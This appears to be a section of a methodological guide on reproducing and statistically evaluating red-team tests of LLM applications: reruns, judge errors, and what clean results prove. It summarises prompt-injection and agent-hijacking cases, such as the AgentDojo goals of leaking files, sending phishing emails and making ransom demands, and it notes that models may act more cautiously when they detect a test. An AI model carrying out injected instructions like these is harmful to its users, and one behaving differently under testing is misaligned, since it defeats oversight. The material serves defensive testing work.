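OpenAI has offered testers a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026, keeping the prompt and settings constant. Every name returned at least 37 different fingerprints, including names with a date that is supposed to fix the version. No fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of any name's responses.

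These results seem to conflict with those of Chauvin and colleagues, who found no changes on any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored in 2025. The results come from different periods, and the fingerprint may also change when a request reaches a different machine, without any lasting change in the model's behaviour. Testers should record fingerprints where available, but a new fingerprint alone doesn't explain why an attack stopped working.

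A better check is to send the model a few fixed, harmless prompts many times before each test and compare the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this with prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, so even a small change to the model alters how often each one appears. The method needs only the text of the responses and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

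### Changing documents, tools and memory

The application around the model changes too. A search may rank a hostile document lower after someone adds a better match, and a web page may change between visits. Earlier attempts can also affect later ones. If the email assistant's inbox still holds yesterday's failed attack, the model may read it along with today's. An assistant with long-term memory may have saved the attacker's instruction or a warning about the attacker.

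Testers can keep one attempt from affecting the next by saving a copy of the accounts, documents and memory, and restoring it before each attempt. They can also replace live web pages with saved copies. When an attack works by building up memory over several sessions, the whole sequence counts as one attempt.

Testers can compare the saved contexts to confirm that the model received the same text each time. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of injection against a system that chooses between fixed options, ran 510 attack cases in three rounds, with five calls per case. The attacks raised the average probability of the attacker's chosen option by 0.0427, 0.0425 and 0.0428. The system selected that option equally often in every round for 506 cases, and the rate differed between rounds for the other four. The requests were identical, so changes in the input cannot explain the remaining differences.

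### Automated testers and judges

Many teams use a language model to write and send attacks, which adds another source of randomness. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to play a fraudster who changes tactics when the target refuses. Two runs from the same script can therefore become different conversations. To reproduce a success, testers should resend the messages that worked instead of restarting the automated attacker. This can still fail in a long conversation, because the target may give a new reply that the next recorded message doesn't fit.

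*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) shows how much automated testers can vary. The researchers had four models each attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times, with the same instructions. The models fully exploited it in 25, 56, 61 and 85 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 runs, and an overloaded service cut short its other 39. Its success rate is 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures, but 100% if they are excluded.

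Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warn against recording an attack as failed when the judge could not evaluate the outcome. They argue that this hides some of the most evasive and severe responses. Testers should count such attempts separately and report the rate both with and without them.

A judge's verdicts can also vary. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give the example of ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. If the judge decides the borderline cases at random, the measured success rate can be anywhere from 70% to 100% for the same responses. In their experiments, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which made the verdicts consistent, though they could still be wrong. When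 success means that a planted string reaches an outside mailbox, testers can check for the string without a judging model.

### Reproduction as the estimation of a rate

Once testers have controlled what they can, they rerun the attack and count the successes to estimate p, the probability that one attempt succeeds under the stated conditions.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 attacks 50 times each, for 19,200 attempts, against a simulated application running on GPT-4o at temperature 1. Many attacks had success rates near zero, while others succeeded much more often. A single try per attack would have made this difference harder to see, because a weak attack sometimes succeeds and a strong one sometimes fails.

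They chose 384 attacks so that the average success rate would have a margin of error of at most five percentage points. They ran each attack 50 times, mainly to limit the cost, and found that further runs barely changed the estimates. But the rate for any one attack is still uncertain after 50 runs, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way if the attack succeeds half the time. GPT-4o also wrote the attacks and judged the results, so the measured rates include any mistakes it made as a judge.

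Most security teams will run far fewer attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds in three of ten reruns. The observed rate is 30%, but ten attempts say little about the true rate. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p̂ in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 11% to 60%. If 30 of 100 succeed, the observed rate is still 30%, but the interval narrows to about 22% to 40%. A report should therefore state the number of successes and the number of attempts, not only the percentage.

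Testers should leave out the run in which they discovered the attack when they calculate its success rate. They chose to investigate the attack because that run succeeded, so including it would inflate the rate.

Testers should also set the number of reruns in advance, because stopping at the first success inflates the reported success rate. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time, and several testers each rerun it until it succeeds, then report one success divided by the number of attempts. Some will succeed on the first or second attempt and report 100% or 50%. The average reported rate over many such tests would be about 26%.

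### The any-of-k rate

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it fails with probability 1−p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1−p)^k.

The any-of-k rate is the share of attack goals in a set that are reached at least once in k attempts. Nguyen and colleagues note that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

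The formula also tells a developer how many reruns to make before giving up on a reported attack. For a 95% chance of seeing it succeed again, k must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1−p), rounded up:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

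A developer who reruns an attack that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of seeing no successes in ten tries. The number of reruns should also allow for uncertainty in the reported rate. After three successes in ten, nine reruns would be enough if the true rate were 30%, but the developer would need more than 25 if it were at the bottom of the interval.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successes will report at least one false success in 63% of 100-attempt series. Nguyen and colleagues encountered a problem of this kind when they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without adding any attack. A judging model counted no successes when each request was tried once, but after 100 attempts at each, it counted at least one success for 50% of the requests. A cruder check, which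 counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent text. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Repetition probably did expose real failures, but the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one attempt doesn't affect another. Memory or a provider that blocks an account after several suspicious messages can break these assumptions. A cache that returns a stored response to a repeated request can make 20 attempts equivalent to one. An adaptive attack breaks the assumptions deliberately, because the attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt.

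The formula also fails when someone applies an average rate to goals of unequal difficulty. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, encountered this in an experiment it published in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services for testing agents, with an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks tried to make the agent do one of five things:

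- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient;
- download and run a malicious program;
- send a two-factor login code to an untrusted recipient;
- send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day;
- email out the user's five largest cloud files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand.

On one attempt each, the average success rate was 57%. After 25 attempts each, it rose to 80%.

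If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and the rate of at least one success in 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%. The tasks must therefore have differed in difficulty, with some attacks failing almost every time. For example, hypothetical success rates of 71% on each of four tasks and zero on a fifth would average 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. CAISI did find large differences between the tasks. It also points out that data theft had a low success rate but would do far more damage than a harmless email. Reporting each goal separately shows how often the attacks work and which harms they cause.

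The same pattern appears in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of automated agents that try to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. Two runs with identical settings had similar totals, with 56 and 52 successes, but 18 cases succeeded in only one of them. The agents reproduced 63 cases in at least one run, compared with about 79 expected if every case had the average 54% chance of success in each run. The second run found several cases that the first had missed, but when the researchers repeated the remaining 37, one more succeeded on the third run and none after that.

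If an attack has failed 30 times, a tester may learn more from trying a different attack than from another 30 attempts. But if it has worked once, repeating it is the only way to learn how often it works.

### What a reproducible finding records

A copy of the hostile text is not enough to reproduce a finding, because the result also depends on everything around it. A useful record covers the following:

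| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Full context | All the text the model received, in order, including the system prompt, retrieved passages and tool results |
| Model version | The exact model name, the provider, the date and time, and any fingerprint |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, response length limit, and which filters were on |
| Tool state | Permissions, account contents, documents and memory at the start of each attempt |
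| Attempts | The numbers planned, completed and interrupted, and the rule for stopping |
| Successes | The count, and whether it refers to attempts or attack goals |
| Judge | The definition of success, and the version, instructions and settings of any judging model |
| Raw outputs | Every response and tool request, including those from failed attempts |

Another team can use the raw outputs to apply a different judge to the same responses. Without them, the team would have to generate new responses and could not tell whether a changed result came from the judge or the model.

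Any record will omit some test conditions. A provider can change its safety filters, serving software or hardware without telling customers, and testers cannot save a copy of a model they rent. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that a replication may therefore fail because the original claim was wrong, the new method differed, or the system changed. An attack that rarely succeeds may also fail to replicate by chance. The date and the results of harmless control prompts help narrow down the cause.

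### Replaying a recorded run and rerunning the attack

To replay a recorded run, a developer steps through the saved context, responses and tool results without calling the model again. This shows what happened in the original run, such as which email the assistant read before it called the mail tool to send a file. The developer can also send the recorded request to a repaired tool and check that the tool now rejects it. Every replay produces the same sequence, so repeating it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

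To rerun the attack, the tester restores the starting conditions and has the model respond again. Measuring the success rate requires reruns. If they all fail, the attack may rarely succeed or the system may have changed, but the original recording is still evidence that the attack worked once.

Testers can also combine the two by restoring a recorded run up to a chosen step and letting the model continue from there. This helps them locate a weakness, but it measures the success rate of only the remaining steps. Suppose an assistant opens a hostile email in half of all attempts, follows the email's instruction in 40% of those cases, and completes the forbidden action in half of the cases where it follows the instruction. The full attack succeeds in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of attempts. Testers who started with the email already open would measure 20%.

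### Retesting after a repair

After a repair, developers hope to see no successes at all. But an attack that fails in every rerun may still work occasionally. With n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an attack fails in all 30 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 9.5%. If the true rate were higher, 30 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For larger numbers of attempts, 3/n is a good approximation of the limit, where n is the number of attempts, so 300 straight failures give a limit of about 1%. These limits assume independent attempts and apply only to the attack tested, under the conditions of the test.

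How much a retest shows depends on how often the attack succeeded before the repair. If it succeeded half the time, 30 failures in a row are strong evidence of an improvement. If it succeeded 4% of the time, an unrepaired application would still produce 30 failures in a row 29% of the time. The team would need about 75 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

The model provider may also have changed something between the two tests, and the developers could mistake the effect of that change for the effect of their repair. To check, they can keep a copy of the old application and alternate attempts between the old and new versions. If the attack now fails on both, the repair may not be the reason.

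If the repair is a new limit in the mail tool, developers can confirm it with an ordinary pass/fail test as well as these reruns. If the repair only changes the system prompt, the code has no fixed rule to check, so developers have to rely on the success rate.

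## What success rates and clean results can prove

A test may produce 40 successes in 1,200 attempts, or none. Readers of the report usually want a broader conclusion, such as that the application is safer than last year's version or safe enough to release. Whether the results support such a conclusion depends on how the testers chose the attacks, how they combined repeated attempts and how often the judge was wrong.

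### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2025 position paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, likens attack success rates to the results of a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive, against 40% on the old one, doctors use these figures to estimate how future patients will fare. But if the trial counted survival after two years for one drug and three for the other, the comparison would mean little, however many patients took part.

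An attack success rate is also an estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity behind it, α, as the true probability of success under a stated threat model. With one attempt per goal,

α = Pr[s(R, G) = 1],

where G is an attack goal drawn at random from all the goals that matter, R is the application's response to an attack with that goal, and s is the success criterion as a perfect judge would apply it. If the attacker has k attempts and needs only one success, the quantity becomes

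α_k = Pr[s(Rᵢ, G) = 1 for at least one i from 1 to k].

Together, the threat model, the goals, the success criterion and the way testers combine attempts determine α. Changing any of them changes α, even if the application stays the same.

Two success rates can show that one application is safer than another only if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, unlike two-year and three-year survival. The second, measurement validity, is that the test measures those quantities accurately, with goals that represent the intended ones and a judge that applies the intended criterion. Running more attempts narrows the confidence intervals but doesn't help meet either condition.

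These conditions apply to comparisons of rates. A tester needs only one reproducible example to show that a stranger's email can make an assistant forward a private file.

### Comparing rates when the number of attempts differs

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, the original researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For the second, they generated a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.99^392 = 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The extra attempts alone could therefore explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that the first method is better, though it may be.

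To test the effect of repetition alone, the Microsoft team sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, 49 times under each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% in most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests succeeded less often, while others that had almost never succeeded began to do so occasionally. The average single-attempt rate doesn't show this change, just as the average in CAISI's experiment didn't show the differences between tasks. The at-least-once rate does show it, because even a small chance of success adds up over 49 attempts.

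The team also repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, without any jailbreak, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best method on the same model and under 60% for most of the others. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack method should at least beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its rates are weak evidence about current products, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of at least one success.

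Changing the attempt limit can even reverse the ranking of two attack methods. On another older model, Nguyen and colleagues found that one method reached 64% of goals with up to 25 responses per goal, while a second reached 32% with one response per goal. When they allowed each method at most five responses, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The new limit also restricted how the first method searched for attacks, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

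*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that shared data sets and judges don't solve this problem, because each attack method usually keeps its own search settings. The paper instead compares methods under the same limit on calls to the target. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, recommends in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* also reporting whether attacks stop at the first success, the median number of attempts needed for a success, and the cost of a success. In a security assessment, the limit should match the number of attempts that the attacker in the threat model could make.

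### Whether the attack goals fit the claim

A test can use the same number of attempts throughout and still measure the wrong thing. In the evaluation of 17 methods, between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful requests succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy the requests were meant to violate. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly acceptable requests. Many only asked whether the model could do something. The evaluation's success rate in this category was above 80% on two OpenAI models, but much of that rate may reflect harmless answers.

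Promptfoo suggests first sending every request without an attack. If many succeed, the test probably has a badly chosen goal or criterion. For example, a company testing an email assistant could count every invoice sent to an outside accountant as a leak, even though its own rules allow staff to send them.

Comparing success rates across kinds of harm also requires care. If attacks obtain salary data in 40% of attempts and payment details in 10%, the assistant may protect payment details better, or the testers may have written weaker attacks for that goal. Chouldechova and colleagues note that evaluators rarely try to match difficulty across categories. Rates for different harms are easier to compare when the requests come from real use, because the rates then measure how often each harm occurs in practice.

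### How judge errors change a success rate

Even with well-chosen goals, the measured rate includes the judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected result is

E(rate) = TPR·α + FPR·(1−α).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two applications. On application A's responses, the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 38% + 8% = 46%. On application B's, it labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 45% + 15% = 60%. Application B looks more vulnerable, although attacks succeed equally often against both. The judge is right 80% of the time on each application, so its overall accuracy would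 not reveal the problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues constructed this example, but they cite an earlier study in which judges did treat models differently. Those judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target and attack method.

If testers know the error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

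α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for application A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for B. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. To find the error rates, people label a sample of responses that the judge has also assessed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for chance in both the test and the labelled sample.

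The correction is unreliable when the judge is inaccurate. If the TPR is 55% and the FPR 45%, the formula divides by their difference, 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether security agents stay within agreed limits, uses a judge that flags too many violations. The paper's main results are the violations that code can verify and the total including the judge's uncorrected flags. It reports the corrected rate only as a secondary check.

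False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Noumi and colleagues calculate what happens if 5% of attacks succeed and the judge is a simple pattern matcher that flags 90% of real successes and 30% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, it would flag 45 of the 50 real successes and 285 of the 950 failures, so only 14% of the flagged attempts would be real successes. A second judge that flags 85% of real successes and 10% of failures could recheck those attempts, leaving about 38 real successes and 29 failures, or 57% real. This gain assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are the same model with different instructions. The error rates are illustrative, but the team had seen the problem in practice. Most of the many jailbreaks their testing software reported were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

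A test can produce a false clean result if the judge misses successful attacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitors transaction agents in production and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Those failures were ordinary errors, not attacks, but a judge can miss successful attacks in the same way. If an attack works 10% of the time and the judge recognises a fifth of its successes, there is a 55% chance that 30 attempts will produce no reported success. With a perfect judge, the chance would be 4%. The study concludes that, without separate human checks, a reported rate of zero from such a judge sets no limit on the true rate.

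### How reliable model judges are

Researchers who compared model judges with people have found anything from near-chance accuracy to almost complete agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under several kinds of attack. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, four established safety judges did little better than guessing. One judge's accuracy fell to 45% on one model's responses. Agreement between judges wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy, because on some topics they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

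The same study adjusted success rates for false positives. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest measured rate had the lowest after this adjustment. That method generates many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, which makes false positives more likely. The study recommends collecting several apparent successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are usually easy to recognise, so the near-chance accuracy applies only to difficult cases. But those are the cases that matter when testers decide which apparent successes to report.

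The choice of judge can also change how attack methods rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight methods, one of which translates requests into less common languages. That method ranked first, with a 96% success rate, when they checked responses for refusal phrases, and last, with 2.7%, when they used a judging model. The researchers examined 50 of the responses it drew from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

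Judges can also err in opposite directions. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared judges with human reviewers and found that one marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while another made fewer such mistakes but agreed with the reviewers less overall. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which offers software for checking judges, found no judge that was reliable in every test. Rewording a response or changing its formatting could alter a verdict.

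Judges appear to do better when asked about a specific event, such as whether an agent deleted a particular file, than when asked whether an answer is harmful. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), two judges compared agents' recorded actions with the exact effect each attack was meant to produce. People checked equal numbers of reported successes and failures, and agreed with one judge 94% of the time and with the other 98%. In every disagreement, the judge had reported a success where the human reviewer found a failure.

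Judging whether an agent succeeded can be hard even with a record of its actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asked five judging models to distinguish tasks that agents had completed from tasks they had wrongly reported as complete. On one of its benchmarks, no judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task description. On another, judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success. The paper tested ordinary task completion, but a judge could also mistake a long, failed attack for a successful one.

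Testers can depend less on the judge by using code to decide most of the result. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, checks the agent's tool calls and sent emails directly. When the result depends on free text, code extracts the relevant passage, a model answers one yes-or-no question about it three times, and the benchmark uses the majority answer. *GreyZone* (2026) likewise requires evidence that protected information reached someone unauthorised.

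### How much evidence a clean result provides

The previous section gave an upper limit on the success rate when the judge is accurate and no attack succeeds. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much such a result should change someone's mind, and concludes that a good testing campaign can be worth thousands of fixed prompts as evidence. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check the calculations.

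Kaur compares two hypotheses, that harmful responses occur at an unacceptable rate p_u or at a lower, acceptable rate p_s. If n attempts are independent and none succeeds, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

The new odds of the unacceptable rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1, the odds stay the same, and if it is 0.1, they fall to a tenth of what they were.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If an application's true attack success rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 is (0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% chance instead of 50%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts reduce the odds of the higher rate tenfold, from 1:1 to 1:10.

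The following table gives the number of clean, independent prompts needed to reduce the odds of the higher rate:

| Rates compared | Twofold | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

These numbers depend partly on Kaur's choice to set the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. If Kaur had compared a 1% rate with zero instead, 230 clean prompts would be enough for a tenfold change. But the required number would still grow about tenfold each time the unacceptable rate became ten times smaller.

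The change required depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds that a system is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should therefore require a hundredfold reduction in those odds. The eight public test suites in the paper contain between 250 and 2,100 items, and most are too small to show such a reduction even at a 1% rate.

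Kaur defines a fixed budget's evidential ceiling as the most that a single result within that budget can change the odds. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Rescoring the same responses can't raise the ceiling, since it adds no information about the system. Counting more kinds of response as harmful could make the event more common and easier to test for, but the result would then describe that broader event.

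A clean result can be stronger evidence about a success rate than one success. In 520 prompts, a 1% rate should produce about five successes and a 0.5% rate between two and three. One success would therefore favour the lower rate, but less strongly than none would. When a rate below about 0.13% is compared with half that rate, one success is stronger evidence than a clean result.

For security, whether a weakness exists often matters more than how often attacks succeed on average. One reproduced leak proves that an attacker can obtain the data. Clean results cannot prove that the data is safe, however many there are, because an attack that the testers never tried might work.

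### Why attempts may count for less than they seem

Kaur's formula assumes that attempts are approximately independent, but test suites often contain many variations on a few templates. If the application resists one version, it will probably resist similar ones. A common correction for this, the design effect, divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of attempts in a group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

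The email assistant plan in the section on scoping calls for running 20 versions of an attack ten times each for every goal. If all 200 attempts fail and are independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1.5%. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same version, is 0.5, the attempts count as roughly 36 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 8%. If each version either always works or never does, repeating it adds no information, and the limit is 14%. The testers can't estimate ρ when every attempt fails, so they have to take it from another test or report limits for several values of ρ. Kaur warns that this correction for correlation is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the groups for a formal interval.

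Reports don't always give enough detail for this calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful. The card didn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce one, but not how often a user would receive one.

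The attacks also have to resemble those the application will face. Using two measures of text similarity, Kaur found that the prompts in two public suites were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real chatbot queries. Most chatbot users aren't attackers, so this comparison doesn't show how closely the suites match real attacks. A clean result limits only the average success rate of attacks like those tested, not the success rate of the best attack a determined attacker could find.

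### Telling safe applications from unsafe ones

A small number of well-designed tests can provide more evidence than thousands of prompts. Kaur replaces the two rates with q₁, the probability that a test procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of n clean tests becomes

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe application 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the application is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). Now suppose each prompt in a fixed suite would succeed 0.1% of the time against an unsafe application and 0.05% of the time against an acceptable one. The suite would need about 4,400 prompts, with no successful attacks, to provide as much evidence.

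Suppose another team succeeds against 90% of unsafe applications and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts harmless oddities as successes. Five clean campaigns by this team reduce the odds that an application is unsafe only about 7.6-fold, which is less than one clean campaign by the first team does. If both of its probabilities were 90%, a clean result would provide no evidence. The success rate against unsafe applications is the same in every case, so it can't show how much evidence a clean result provides. Kaur chose these probabilities to illustrate the point and didn't measure them.

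An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last response, has completed one campaign, not 100 independent tests. Repeating the campaign independently requires starting over with a different tester or random seed and no shared notes.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to be unsafe. The company could give the team a copy of the email assistant with a planted weakness, without telling them which copy has it. If the team finds the weakness in only two of ten campaigns, its failure to break the real assistant is little evidence that the assistant is safe. According to Kaur, AI laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

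Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. A planted weakness may be easier to find than a real one, and a model may behave more cautiously if it recognises a test. In either case, testers would overestimate how much a clean result proves.

### Whether adaptive testing escapes these limits

Skilled attackers learn from each response rather than sampling prompts at random, so their tests arguably shouldn't need to become ten times larger whenever a failure becomes ten times rarer. Kaur accepts that this could change the result, and says an adaptive method would show it if the amount of testing it needed grew more slowly than the rarity of the harm.

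Research on rare events provides some evidence of this. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a model gives a specified rare output in response to one fixed prompt. They alter the parameters of a copy until it produces that output much more often, and then correct for the change. If p(y) is the original model's probability of giving response y, q(y) is the altered copy's, and Φ(y) is 1 when y contains the event and 0 otherwise, the event's true probability is

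μ = E_q[Φ(y) · p(y)/q(y)],

where E_q is the average over responses from the altered copy. If the copy gives a certain response 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an event.

The method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in its most easily checked tests, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of altering the model. On the smaller of two models, each estimate used 128 samples. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of these estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Kaur's limit on ordinary sampling therefore doesn't apply to every kind of test.

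The gain doesn't carry over directly to most application tests. The method needs the model's parameters, which customers of a commercial provider don't have. It also needs a fixed prompt and a precise definition of the event, whereas an attacker can vary the prompt and may cause harm that nobody anticipated. Yang and colleagues used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones. They also warn that the altered copy may miss some of the ways an event can happen, which would make the estimate unreliable.

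Related methods have similar requirements. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reweights samples, and with 1,000 samples it came close to results that took 10,000 with ordinary sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and generates more continuations of partial responses that seem to be heading towards the event, so the tester needs control over how the model generates text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works on the model's internal activity.

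Other researchers extrapolate from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful behaviour. The highest probability they observed rose predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a method that predicts success within 1,000 attempts from the results of 100, by estimating how success rates vary between goals. These forecasts assume that later queries resemble earlier ones, so a new kind of attack could make them wrong.

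Adaptive attackers mostly search for a prompt that works rather than estimate a probability. A successful search proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how common it is. If the search fails, Kaur's second formula still applies, and the result is only as informative as the procedure's ability to distinguish unsafe applications from acceptable ones. Adaptive campaigns can therefore need far fewer tests than a fixed suite, but testers have to measure that ability before relying on a clean result.

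Kaur also suggests that adaptive testing could be less informative than it appears. If a model detects a test and follows one cautious policy throughout, all its responses reflect that policy, and further attempts add little information. Kaur presents this as an argument, not a proof, and considers the effect of adaptive testing on rare harms the most important open question for the theory.

### What testers can claim after a clean result

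In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the reports described how strongly results within a group were related. Without these figures, readers can't work out what conclusions a low rate or a clean result supports.

For the email assistant, a supportable claim might read: "This version did not forward a planted file in response to any of 20 attack emails, each tried ten times. The 95% upper limit on the success rate for emails of this kind is 1.5% if the attempts were independent, and 14% if repeated runs of an email always give the same result. The same testers found a planted weakness in eight of ten control campaigns." The testers would also report how they detected a forwarded file and how many attempts they could not score. Claiming that "the assistant is secure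 against prompt injection" would go beyond this evidence, since the test covered one goal, one entry point and 20 emails.

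## Controlled experiments with fixed test suites

A fixed test suite is a set of prewritten attacks that testers run unchanged against every target. This lets them change one thing, such as the model or the system prompt, and see how the results differ.

### The parts of an automated test

Most automated tests have four parts: a library of attacks, a connector that sends each attack to the target and collects the response, a judge that decides whether the attack succeeded, and a report that totals the verdicts. Three well-known open-source tools divide these parts differently.

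NVIDIA's *garak* is a scanner with a built-in library of attacks, grouped into probes. It connects to the target through generators and checks the responses with detectors. According to NVIDIA, a user only has to name the target, and garak by default runs every active probe with the detectors that probe recommends. The security-tool review site AppSec Santa says that other components organise the run and compile the results. The defaults make a first scan easy, but they also determine what counts as a successful attack, which may not match the rules of the company whose application is being tested.

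Microsoft's PyRIT is a Python framework. Security teams use it to write their own scripts, which suits attacks that unfold over several messages.

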